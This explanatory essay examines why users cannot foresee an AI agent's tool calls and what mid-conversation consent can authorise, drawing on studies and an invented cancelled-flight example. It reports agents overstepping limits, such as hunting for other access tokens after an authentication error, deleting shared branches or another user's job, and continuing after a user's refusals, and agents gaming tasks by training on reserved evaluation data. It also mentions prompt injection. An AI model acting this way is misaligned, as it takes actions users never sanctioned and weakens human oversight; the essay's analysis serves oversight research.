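# Overseeing an AI assistant whose actions during a conversation cannot be foreseen

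## How an assistant acts during a conversation

An AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that converses with a person. Many assistants can also take actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending email, changing calendar entries and spending money. They do this through *tools*, which are ordinary software that a developer has connected to the model. A *tool call* is one request by the assistant to run a tool. People usually call an assistant an *agent* when it carries out many steps on its own.

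A user often cannot tell beforehand which tool calls such an assistant will make in response to a request. This complicates *oversight*, meaning a person's ability to know what the assistant is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. A user can read an assistant's text and ignore it, but an assistant that sends email may send a message before the user knows it exists.

### The action loop

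A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, wrapped around the model, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the procedure in the documentation of its toolkit for building agents. It runs roughly like this:

1. The model receives the user's message, together with the conversation so far and a description of each available tool.
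2. The model produces text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call names the tool and fills in its inputs, such as a city and a date for a flight search.
3. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation again, now with the result in it, and produces its next output.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call in it. The user gets that output as the answer.

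The documentation gives a small example in which a programmer asks the agent, in one sentence, to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. They pass, and it writes a one-line report. Of the agent's five tool calls, only the first is easy to guess from the programmer's request.

Control does not return to the user between these turns. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but otherwise the model's own output ends the loop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. Blocking a tool call does not end the loop or cancel the task. When the user or a rule blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach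 or reports that it could not proceed.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median was 2. One request in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more. A user can grow used to short, harmless chains of tool calls and then start a very long one with a message that looks no different.

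Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar average from a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, and occasionally more than a hundred. It took more when people delegated more, with about 8 actions per prompt when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about both what to do and how to do it.

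Nearly all such counts come from programming. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, found the same pattern in 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Users sent few messages, and each message started its own loop. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) provides some evidence for office work, using logs from Microsoft 365. One user turn led to 9.38 model calls in a "deep research" product and 2.49 in ordinary workplace chat. A model call is one pass through the loop and may contain no tool call, so these numbers are not exactly comparable with the coding ones. They still suggest that delegated work in general involves long chains, and that ordinary chat involves shorter ones.

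### Three properties of an action

Most tool calls matter very little. Listing the files in a folder, for example, changes nothing. To identify the ones that matter, it helps to ask whether the action can be undone, whether it affects anyone outside the conversation, and whether the user asked for it.

**Whether it can be undone.** Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a default policy for each:

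| Class | Meaning | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the assistant changes | Act |
| Restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step gets acceptably close, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved earlier |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
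| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Waghmare and Sufi place a change in the "restorable" class only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever wants to restore it can do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition excludes a lot, so the class is narrower than it sounds. A backup does not help once someone has read a message, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that restoring a file on one's own machine does not retract a public software release.

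An undo command can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file and a second writer then change it, before restoring the saved copy. This erased the second writer's changes every time.

Chat interfaces can also mislead users about what can be undone, because they often let users edit or delete an earlier message and start again from there. Doing so does not recall an email the assistant has already sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always roll back by truncating the conversation, from the state of the world, which can be restored only partly or not at all.

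Irreversible actions seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and almost half were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even so, 0.8% is one call in 125, so at ten calls per message a user would encounter an irreversible action about once every dozen messages. This estimate combines figures from two different populations, so only its order of magnitude can be trusted, if that.

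The labels are also unreliable. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with an AI system's help, the new ratings matched the draft list for only 75 of them, and nearly all the others were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

**An action may affect outsiders**, meaning anyone who took no part in the conversation, such as the recipient of an email, a colleague whose meeting moves, or a hotel that loses a booking. This overlaps with reversibility, because information disclosed to an outsider cannot be taken back, but the two are distinct. Deleting the only copy of one's own notes is irreversible but affects nobody else, while reserving a table affects the restaurant but can be reversed with a phone call. Unlike the user, outsiders cannot see the conversation that led to the action. *When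 Agents Act Unwatched* argues that they still need a way to challenge the action, so that a customer can get a wrong record corrected without access to an employee's agent.

A list of tools cannot show whether the user asked for an action, since the same call to the same email tool may be exactly what the user wanted or something the user never considered. It is also a matter of degree. The user may have named the action, it may follow naturally from the request, or the assistant may have added it. Actions that the user named are probably the minority. In Anthropic's 400,000 coding sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People delegate largely to avoid making decisions such as what to name each file. Many welcome actions are therefore ones the user didn't ask for, so the lack of a request is not enough by itself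 to show that something is wrong.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much the user takes part depends on the product's design as well as on the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. They illustrate this with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request the same and varying only the user's role.

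| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out the tasks, can take over the agent's work at any time | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | Plans and does the work, asks which literature to pursue |
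| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action | Displays its plan without inviting comment, picks the datasets, asks for an access key |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log, and can do nothing else except shut the agent off | Delivers a finished report |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a user who wants to stay informed, because the user goes from being a consultant, who still shapes the work, to an approver, who sees only what the agent raises. Feng and colleagues note that at level 4, disengaged users may approve actions without thinking, and the agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to raise.

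A single product can operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to rate 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Once a company had set them up, business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single chat window can cover most of the range. In ChatGPT Agent, users type both factual questions (level 1) and requests that lead to autonomous action on websites (level 4) into the same text box. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests have real-world consequences.

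### An invented example: the cancelled flight

In an invented example, a user has connected an assistant to an email account, a calendar and a payment card. The user is due to fly out this evening for a client meeting tomorrow morning, and writes, "my flight was cancelled, sort out the trip". The assistant might take ten actions in response.

| | Action | Can it be undone? | Does it affect outsiders? | Did the user ask for it? |
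|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for the booking | Nothing to undo | No | Implied |
| 2 | Search for replacement flights | Nothing to undo | No | Implied |
| 3 | Place a free 24-hour hold on a seat | Yes, it lapses | Barely | Implied |
| 4 | Buy a new ticket for tomorrow afternoon | Partly, for a fee | Yes, the airline | Probably, though at no stated price |
| 5 | Accept the airline's refund, giving up its free rebooking | No | Yes, the airline | Unclear |
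| 6 | Move the client meeting in the shared calendar | The entry, yes; the notices to invitees, no | Yes, everyone invited | Unclear |
| 7 | Email the client to explain the delay | No | Yes, the client | No |
| 8 | Cancel tonight's non-refundable hotel room | No | Yes, the hotel | No |
| 9 | Email the user's passport details to a travel agent | No | Yes, the agent | No |
| 10 | Delete the old booking emails | For 30 days, from the bin | No | No |

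Each action has a reason. The assistant found no seats for tonight, so it bought one for tomorrow, which conflicted with the meeting and the hotel booking. The travel agent asked for passport details to issue the ticket. An assistant could carry out each of these steps correctly and still leave the user worse off, for instance if the user would rather have taken a night train and kept both the room and the meeting.

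### The design problem

Suppose that the assistant asks before every action. The user, perhaps in an airport queue, must then answer ten *approval requests*. Each one pauses the work until the user allows or refuses a specific action. The first two concern searches that change nothing. The passport email comes ninth, and by then the user may well have approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. On Zhu and colleagues' figures, the same policy would interrupt the user 30 times or more for one coding request in ten. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but that interest does not affect how many requests the policy would produce.

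Suppose instead that the assistant asks the user nothing, or leaves the decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The user reads that everything is arranged and that the new flight leaves tomorrow afternoon. The user finds out later, if at all, that the hotel room is lost, the rebooking was given up and the passport scan is in a stranger's inbox.

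An obvious compromise is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would interrupt the user by replaying 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack. Under their rule, the agent asks before any action less recoverable than the "restorable" class, and the rule is stricter once the agent has read data that it could pass on. The agent would have paused 1,904 times in 8,761 tool calls, or about 1.6 times per run. That is far less often than asking every time, but about as often as under a much cruder rule that asks before any change and ignores reading, which would have led to 1,895 pauses. No real users answered these requests, so the replay cannot show whether people would have decided well. The rule also takes no account of what the user wanted. In the cancelled-flight case, it would stop the assistant before booking the new ticket, which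 the user almost certainly expects, and before cancelling the hotel, which the user has no reason to expect.

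## Why users cannot foresee the assistant's actions

If the user with the cancelled flight had known that the assistant would give up the hotel room, they could have prevented it by adding one sentence to the request. Users fail to foresee such actions for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. Clearer instructions help with only some of them.

### The request leaves the means open

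An instruction such as "Sort out the trip" describes a result but leaves out the price limit, the airline and the people to inform, all of which the assistant has to settle before it can act. Users omit some details on purpose and others because they never thought of them. A participant in Shome, Krishnan and Das's *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026) said of facts that seem obvious to a person, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another complained that the agent planned a holiday without asking whether the room should have one bed or two.

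Restricting an assistant's access limits what it can do, but users still cannot foresee what it will do within those limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed software practitioners whose agents had done unexpected things without exceeding their permissions. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the README, a software project's introductory document.

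### Each action depends on what the last one returned

Even a precise request does not determine the assistant's actions in advance, because each result in the action loop shapes the next step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a result depends on both the action and the state of the outside world at that moment, such as files, prices and the time. The fifth action therefore depends on four results that do not exist when the user presses send. Even if each step left only three sensible choices, ten steps would allow 59,049 sequences. Some products ask the user to approve a plan first, but the model writes that plan before it has most of the results.

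An agent is especially likely to surprise its user when a step fails, because it then looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log, describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task. Although nothing in the original request suggested that the agent would look for credentials, it began searching configuration files and system settings for other access tokens, which might have been meant for different work.

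An agent can also work around a user's refusal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

### The same request can lead to different actions

An assistant given the same request twice may act differently each time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal explain that one different token can lead to a different search query, which returns different results, and these affect all the later steps. In their running example, a customer-support agent given the same message may ask a clarifying question on one run, look up the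 account on another and recommend passing the case to a person on a third.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called *temperature*. At zero, the software is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. Runs still differ, because small numerical differences on the provider's servers can change which token is most likely, and because web pages and databases change. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, compared two runs of the same model on 980 coding tasks at temperature zero. On 113 of the tasks (11.5%), the model passed in one run and failed in the other.

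A changed outcome does not show which actions changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the actions themselves, running six models ten times each on 19 tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan computed two scores, each running from 0 to 1:

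- Tool order. For each pair of runs, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. The average was 0.87.
- Inputs. At each step, divide the number of inputs that two runs share by the number of distinct inputs in both runs together. The average was 0.69.

A user could guess fairly well that the assistant would search the inbox and then create a calendar entry, but less well what it would search for or write in the entry. Vague requests made these details harder to guess. The score for inputs was 0.52 for tasks like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

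Yagubyan found that variation in inputs did not predict failure, and much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" on one run and "alice" on the next. This is reassuring about whether the task gets done, but less so for a user who cares how an email to a client is worded, since the wording is one of the inputs that can vary.

The models Yagubyan tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. It scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on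 each run, but the order varied.

The last finding seems to conflict with Yagubyan's finding that tool order was fairly stable. The most likely explanation is task length. Yagubyan's tasks usually took two or three tool calls, while one of the two test sets that Rabanser and colleagues used consists of open-ended research problems with many possible routes. If so, the order of actions is hardest to guess in the tasks that people most want to delegate. Neither study tested whether people could predict what an agent would do. The "predictability" measure that Rabanser and colleagues report is about whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

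### The user may be wrong about the task

Users also base their expectations on beliefs that may be false or out of date. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate setup with its own packages. The programmer saw only part of the situation and based the request on a wrong conclusion.

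Incomplete or incorrect instructions seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. These figures come from an exploratory annotation of programming sessions, and "incomplete" is a broad category, so they do not mean that users are mistaken about half the time.

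When a user is mistaken about the cause of a problem, they will wrongly predict either what the agent does or what effect it has. Suppose a user asks the agent to reinstall a package to fix an error, but the error comes from using the wrong environment. If the agent reinstalls the package, the user has correctly predicted the action but not its effect, because the error remains. If the agent switches environments, it fixes the error by doing something the user did not ask for and had no reason to expect, so the more helpful action is harder to predict.

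Results on Ruan and colleagues' benchmark suggest that agents could become much more helpful in this way. The benchmark has 390 constructed scenarios about software, personal preferences, culture and education, and in each one the user believes something false. Another language model graded the proposed solutions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was only asked to help, its solutions scored 24 on average. Telling it to work out the user's beliefs first raised the score to 37, and adding ten turns of earlier conversation raised it to 68. An assistant built to do this routinely would depart from the user's literal words more often, and would need to explain why when it did.

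### Users learn what the assistant does from outcomes

A good interface could make up for some of this by showing in advance what the assistant is likely to do. To study how people manage with existing interfaces, Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator (since folded into ChatGPT Agent) and Manus. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each thought aloud while spending 20 minutes on each of two tasks, out of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a short talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

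Participants generally did not know what would happen when they sent a request. Many hesitated because they worried that the agent would do far more than they wanted, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some tried to reduce the risk by giving only the first step of the task, but the agent then treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they felt the first message had to be perfect. Participants learned what the agents could do by trial and error, and what they learned applied only to the task at hand.

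Users misread what was happening even while the agents were working. Operator repeatedly asked users to take over its browser to log in to Google Slides, and some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. When Operator failed, it generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Manus showed a detailed log of its steps, but users with quite different preferences for progress reports found the logs hard to read.

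Participants still liked the agents, giving them average usability ratings of about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that users understand what an agent is doing. The study was small, its tasks were deliberately easy, and some of the confusion among complete beginners may have been due to unfamiliarity.

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who used agents for software work, then surveyed 115 more. The participants were not beginners. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. Almost half the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. One approved an action, but the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected. Another could not see what the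 *subagents*, helpers that the main agent starts, were doing or what instructions they had.

These practitioners learned mostly by checking. Of those surveyed, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% read its logs or displayed reasoning. Checking works well for code, which someone can inspect before using it, but much less well for an email that has already been sent.

Because practitioners could not predict individual actions, they relied on rules of thumb when granting permissions. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Most were less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that did not fit the task (67.3%). A majority would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator control of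 the machine (56.1%). These rules limit the damage from unexpected actions, and a person can apply them without predicting what the agent will do. However, the person still has to read the requests, and only 47.7% reported reading them carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default.

### When the unforeseen action is dangerous

Most surprises are harmless, like slides that turn out to be web pages. For the rest, Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

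1. Overeagerness. The agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way.
2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
3. Planted instructions, usually called *prompt injection*. Someone hides commands in a web page, file or tool result, and these redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
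4. Misaligned goals. The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

Its incident log includes an example of overeagerness in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and they can exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent tried to delete the job whose name matched best, although it could have belonged to someone else. The user had explicitly asked for a cancellation but could not have foreseen which job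 the agent would try to cancel.

Anthropic published these cases to explain a classifier that blocks such actions, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also suggest which dangers better instructions could reduce. Asking the assistant to "delete my local branches that are already merged" would probably have prevented the first incident. Planted instructions are different because they appear in text the user has never seen, and clear wording might not restrain a model with its own goals either.

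### Actions the provider builds in

Some actions have little to do with the user's request because the provider has built them into the product. Saving a memory is the most ordinary example. Since July 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude has stored its memory as separate entries that it reads and updates during conversations. Before that, the product made a daily summary. A passing remark can now change Claude's memory during the conversation.

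In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, for rare and extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour by the user. The announcement covers only those two models, which newer ones have since replaced, so users cannot tell from it whether current models have the same ability.

A product may even contact another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, which began rolling out on May 7, 2026, that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of a serious concern about the user. According to OpenAI's help page, personal accounts in most countries can have one contact each, but the feature is unavailable in shared business and school workspaces. The feature is optional,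 so users who set it up know that OpenAI may send a notification, but not which conversation might prompt one. Unlike with an ordinary tool call, the model does not decide on its own to send the notification.

### Does experience cure the problem?

A regular user can surely predict more than a beginner. Yagubyan's results imply that on clearly specified tasks, someone who had watched a few runs would know roughly which tools the assistant would use next. Shome and colleagues, who saw participants adjust their expectations within a single session, expect some of the difficulties to fade as users gain experience and models improve.

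Even an experienced user, however, may never have seen the rare actions that oversight is mostly about. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, approximated long experience by repeating one job, improving a program that predicts late flights. They paired three agent programs with each of two models and ran each pairing 52 times with the same data, instructions and budget. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the written rules about data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. At that rate, a user who had run the job 30 times would have a better than one-in-three chance of never having seen a violation.

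Learning from the agent's results would also have misled that user about which runs most needed checking, because the seven highest-scoring runs all broke the rules.

What a user learns can also go out of date. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated the experiment with a larger model from the same family. The results improved on average, but by less than the typical variation between identical runs, and the improvement was more than twice as large with one agent program as with the other two. Experience with a model in one product may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also point out that the software behind a hosted model can change at any time. Their experiment measured the quality of results on a single task, so it is only indirect evidence about which actions an agent takes.

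Newer models could in principle behave more consistently, which would make past experience a better guide to their actions. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But three runs are few, and quite different actions can earn similar grades. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem.

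The survey of practitioners cannot show whether experience helps users foresee an assistant's actions, because Salerno and colleagues did not compare experienced users with newcomers. About 61% of respondents had used AI assistants for more than a year, and doubts about agents' claimed actions were still widespread. However, 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time. Familiarity may thus improve users' guesses while making them less attentive to wrong ones.

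With practice, the user with the cancelled flight would expect the assistant to search the inbox, look for seats and probably buy a ticket, and might learn to add "don't cancel anything without asking". The request for passport details would still surprise them, because it depended on what a travel agent happened to write back that evening.

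## What consent given during a conversation can authorise

Suppose the assistant rebooking the cancelled flight stops before its ninth action and asks, "The travel agent needs your passport details to issue the ticket. Shall I send them?" The user taps "yes". That could authorise sending the passport number alone or a scan of the whole page, to this travel agent only or to any agent who asks later. The *scope of consent* is the set of actions and consequences that an agreement covers, and a one-word answer leaves much of it unclear.

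The scope of consent matters because consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024), an article on privacy law, quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". For example, an assistant that emails a passport scan has leaked it unless it had permission to send it.

### The usual conditions

In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) break valid medical consent into seven elements. The patient must be competent and must decide voluntarily. The doctor must disclose the material information and recommend a plan, and the patient must understand both. The patient must then decide in favour of the plan and authorise it. Material information is what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives, so the doctor does not have to list every conceivable risk.

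Consent is also limited in scope and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an action "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Consent ends when a patient changes their mind, however often they agreed before. European data protection law similarly requires separate consent for each purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time, as *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains.

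Beauchamp and Faden point out that "informed consent" has two meanings. It can mean that a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and free from others' control. It can also mean an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A thoughtful 15-year-old may give the first kind but usually not the second, and an adult who signs without reading gives only the second. Even professionals confuse consent with the procedure around it. In a 1982 Louis Harris and Associates poll that asked US physicians what informed consent meant, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient.

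A tap on "Allow" always satisfies the software's rules, so the tool call runs. Whether the user has authorised the action in the fuller sense depends on the other conditions, most of which are harder to meet in the middle of a task.

### Disclosure and understanding

The user usually learns about an action from the assistant proposing it. In the flight example, the assistant might ask, "The airline is offering a full refund. Accept it?" The question is accurate, but it omits that accepting the refund means giving up the free rebooking. That fact is material because a reasonable traveller would need it to choose.

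Doctors also describe the treatments they recommend, but the law sets a standard for what they must disclose. People who act for others have a similar duty. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the rule that an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, or should know, the other person would want. Kolt considers this rule hard to apply to AI because how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. If the assistant never mentioned the rebooking, it may have missed the airline's terms or processed them and left them out. The user cannot tell which happened and would be equally misled in both cases.

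Even a candid assistant cannot disclose steps it has not worked out yet, such as moving the meeting and cancelling the room after it buys the new ticket. Solove describes a similar problem with personal data, where even experts cannot fully predict what algorithms will do with it. Longer notices do not solve this, because people do not read them, and shorter ones are too vague to inform anyone.

In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) imagine an agent that books a non-refundable flight, and ask whether a user can consent to choices made by a process too complex to interpret. Requiring users to understand that process seems too demanding, since travellers do not know how a human travel agent's mind works either. They need to know that the ticket is non-refundable, and they can learn that from a good approval request.

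Philosophers also disagree about whether the user must actually understand the request or only have a fair chance to. If a fair chance is enough, as some hold, a user who agrees to a clear request without paying attention to it has still consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this view with the example of a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk. The doctor should explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. An assistant that gets a "yes" one second after displaying a page of ticket conditions has a similar reason to check that the user understood them before it pays.

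### Voluntariness when the work is half done

By the time the assistant asks for the passport details, it has bought the new ticket and given up the free rebooking. If the user refuses, the travel agent cannot issue the ticket, and the user may have no flight. If the assistant had asked at the start, the user could have booked directly with an airline without sending the travel agent anything.

An assistant can do a task in an order that leaves the user without acceptable alternatives by the time it asks for consent. The request still looks like a free choice, with one button for "yes" and another for "no". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, adopts a definition of coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. By that definition, a badly ordered task can come close to coercion even if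 nobody threatens the user or intends to coerce them.

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, argue that digital consent is most valid when people rarely have to choose, can easily imagine the potential harm, and have a reason to take the choice seriously. An assistant often makes frequent requests during a task, which can cause approval fatigue. Saying "yes" lets the work continue, which gives people a reason to answer quickly rather than seriously. Some harms are also easier to imagine than others. Most people can picture what a thief might do with a passport scan, but few would expect anything to go wrong when an airline offers them a refund.

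### Scope: one "yes" and its neighbours

Suppose the user agrees to move a client meeting to the evening. The calendar software then notifies everyone invited, and the assistant also emails the client to explain the delay. The user probably expected the notices, since they are a normal part of moving a meeting. The email is a separate act, and the user might have preferred to phone the client or give a different reason.

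The assistant could defend the email by redescribing what the user agreed to. The user approved "moving the meeting", which is part of "dealing with the client", which is part of "sorting out the trip". A broad enough description covers almost anything, so consent should cover only the action as described to the user when they agreed, together with its obvious consequences.

Products can also widen the scope openly by offering to turn one approval into a *standing permission*, which allows a whole class of actions without asking again. Solove discusses a precedent, the US law on video rental records, which required written consent at the time of each disclosure until Congress relaxed it in 2012. The legal scholar William McGeveran argued that people who decide video by video think about each title, while people who give blanket consent may forget the ones they would rather keep private. Similarly,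 a user who allows "sending email" while thinking of the airline may forget that the permission also covers emails to the client. Narrow approvals do not give complete protection either, because steps that each look permitted can add up to a forbidden result.

Refusals should be treated differently from consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's "no" often stands even when the patient lacks the information or capacity for a valid "yes". An assistant should likewise respect a refusal from a user who has not fully understood the request. But it is sometimes unclear whether the user has refused a result or only one way of reaching it. The user who blocks the passport email may object to email, to this travel agent, or to sharing the document with anyone. If the assistant uploads the scan to the agent's website instead, it has assumed without asking that the user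 objected only to email.

### Withdrawal after the fact

Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to reserve a table. The reservation fails, so the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. In the flight example, an assistant that contacted three travel agents could leave passport scans with all three, although only one sold the user a ticket.

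Stopping the work can also be difficult if the assistant has passed part of it to other AI agents. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user withdraws consent, these agents may continue, assuming it still holds. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem in AI training. A person can quickly agree to the use of their data, but removing its influence from a trained model is slow, expensive and perhaps impossible.

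Solove sees the right to withdraw as giving people a way out even when their original consent was very doubtful. An irreversible action removes that way out, so a "yes" to the passport email has to be sound when the user gives it. A hasty "yes" to the free hold on a seat does little harm because the user can still withdraw it.

### People nobody asked

The user's consent covers the user's own interests, not those of the client or the other people invited to the meeting. This limit often does not matter, because people routinely move meetings and cancel rooms without asking everyone affected, and social convention or a contract usually settles what they owe each other.

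Other people's information is a harder case. If a colleague were travelling too, the assistant might find both passports in the same email thread and send both. The user cannot consent for the colleague, who may not know the assistant exists. Jenkins et al. suggest that agents acting for several people will need some form of group consent or negotiation, but leave open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders.

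### Authority in agency law

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. In agency law, the *principal* is the person for whom someone acts, and the *agent* is the one who acts under the principal's control. An agent can have authority of two kinds:

- *Actual authority* covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done.
- *Apparent authority* covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, because of something the principal has said or done.

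An agent's private instructions can conflict with what others have been told the agent may do. Suppose a manager tells a hotel that a secretary handles all bookings, but privately tells the secretary never to cancel one. Cancelling a room would break the manager's instruction, but the hotel could usually rely on the cancellation. The manager would have to take the matter up with the secretary.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the US rules, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, so the rules apply to software only by analogy. Kolt argues that the analogy is useful because the instructions given to human and AI agents are always incomplete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify the website, products, customers or acceptable marketing methods,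 so the agent has to use discretion.

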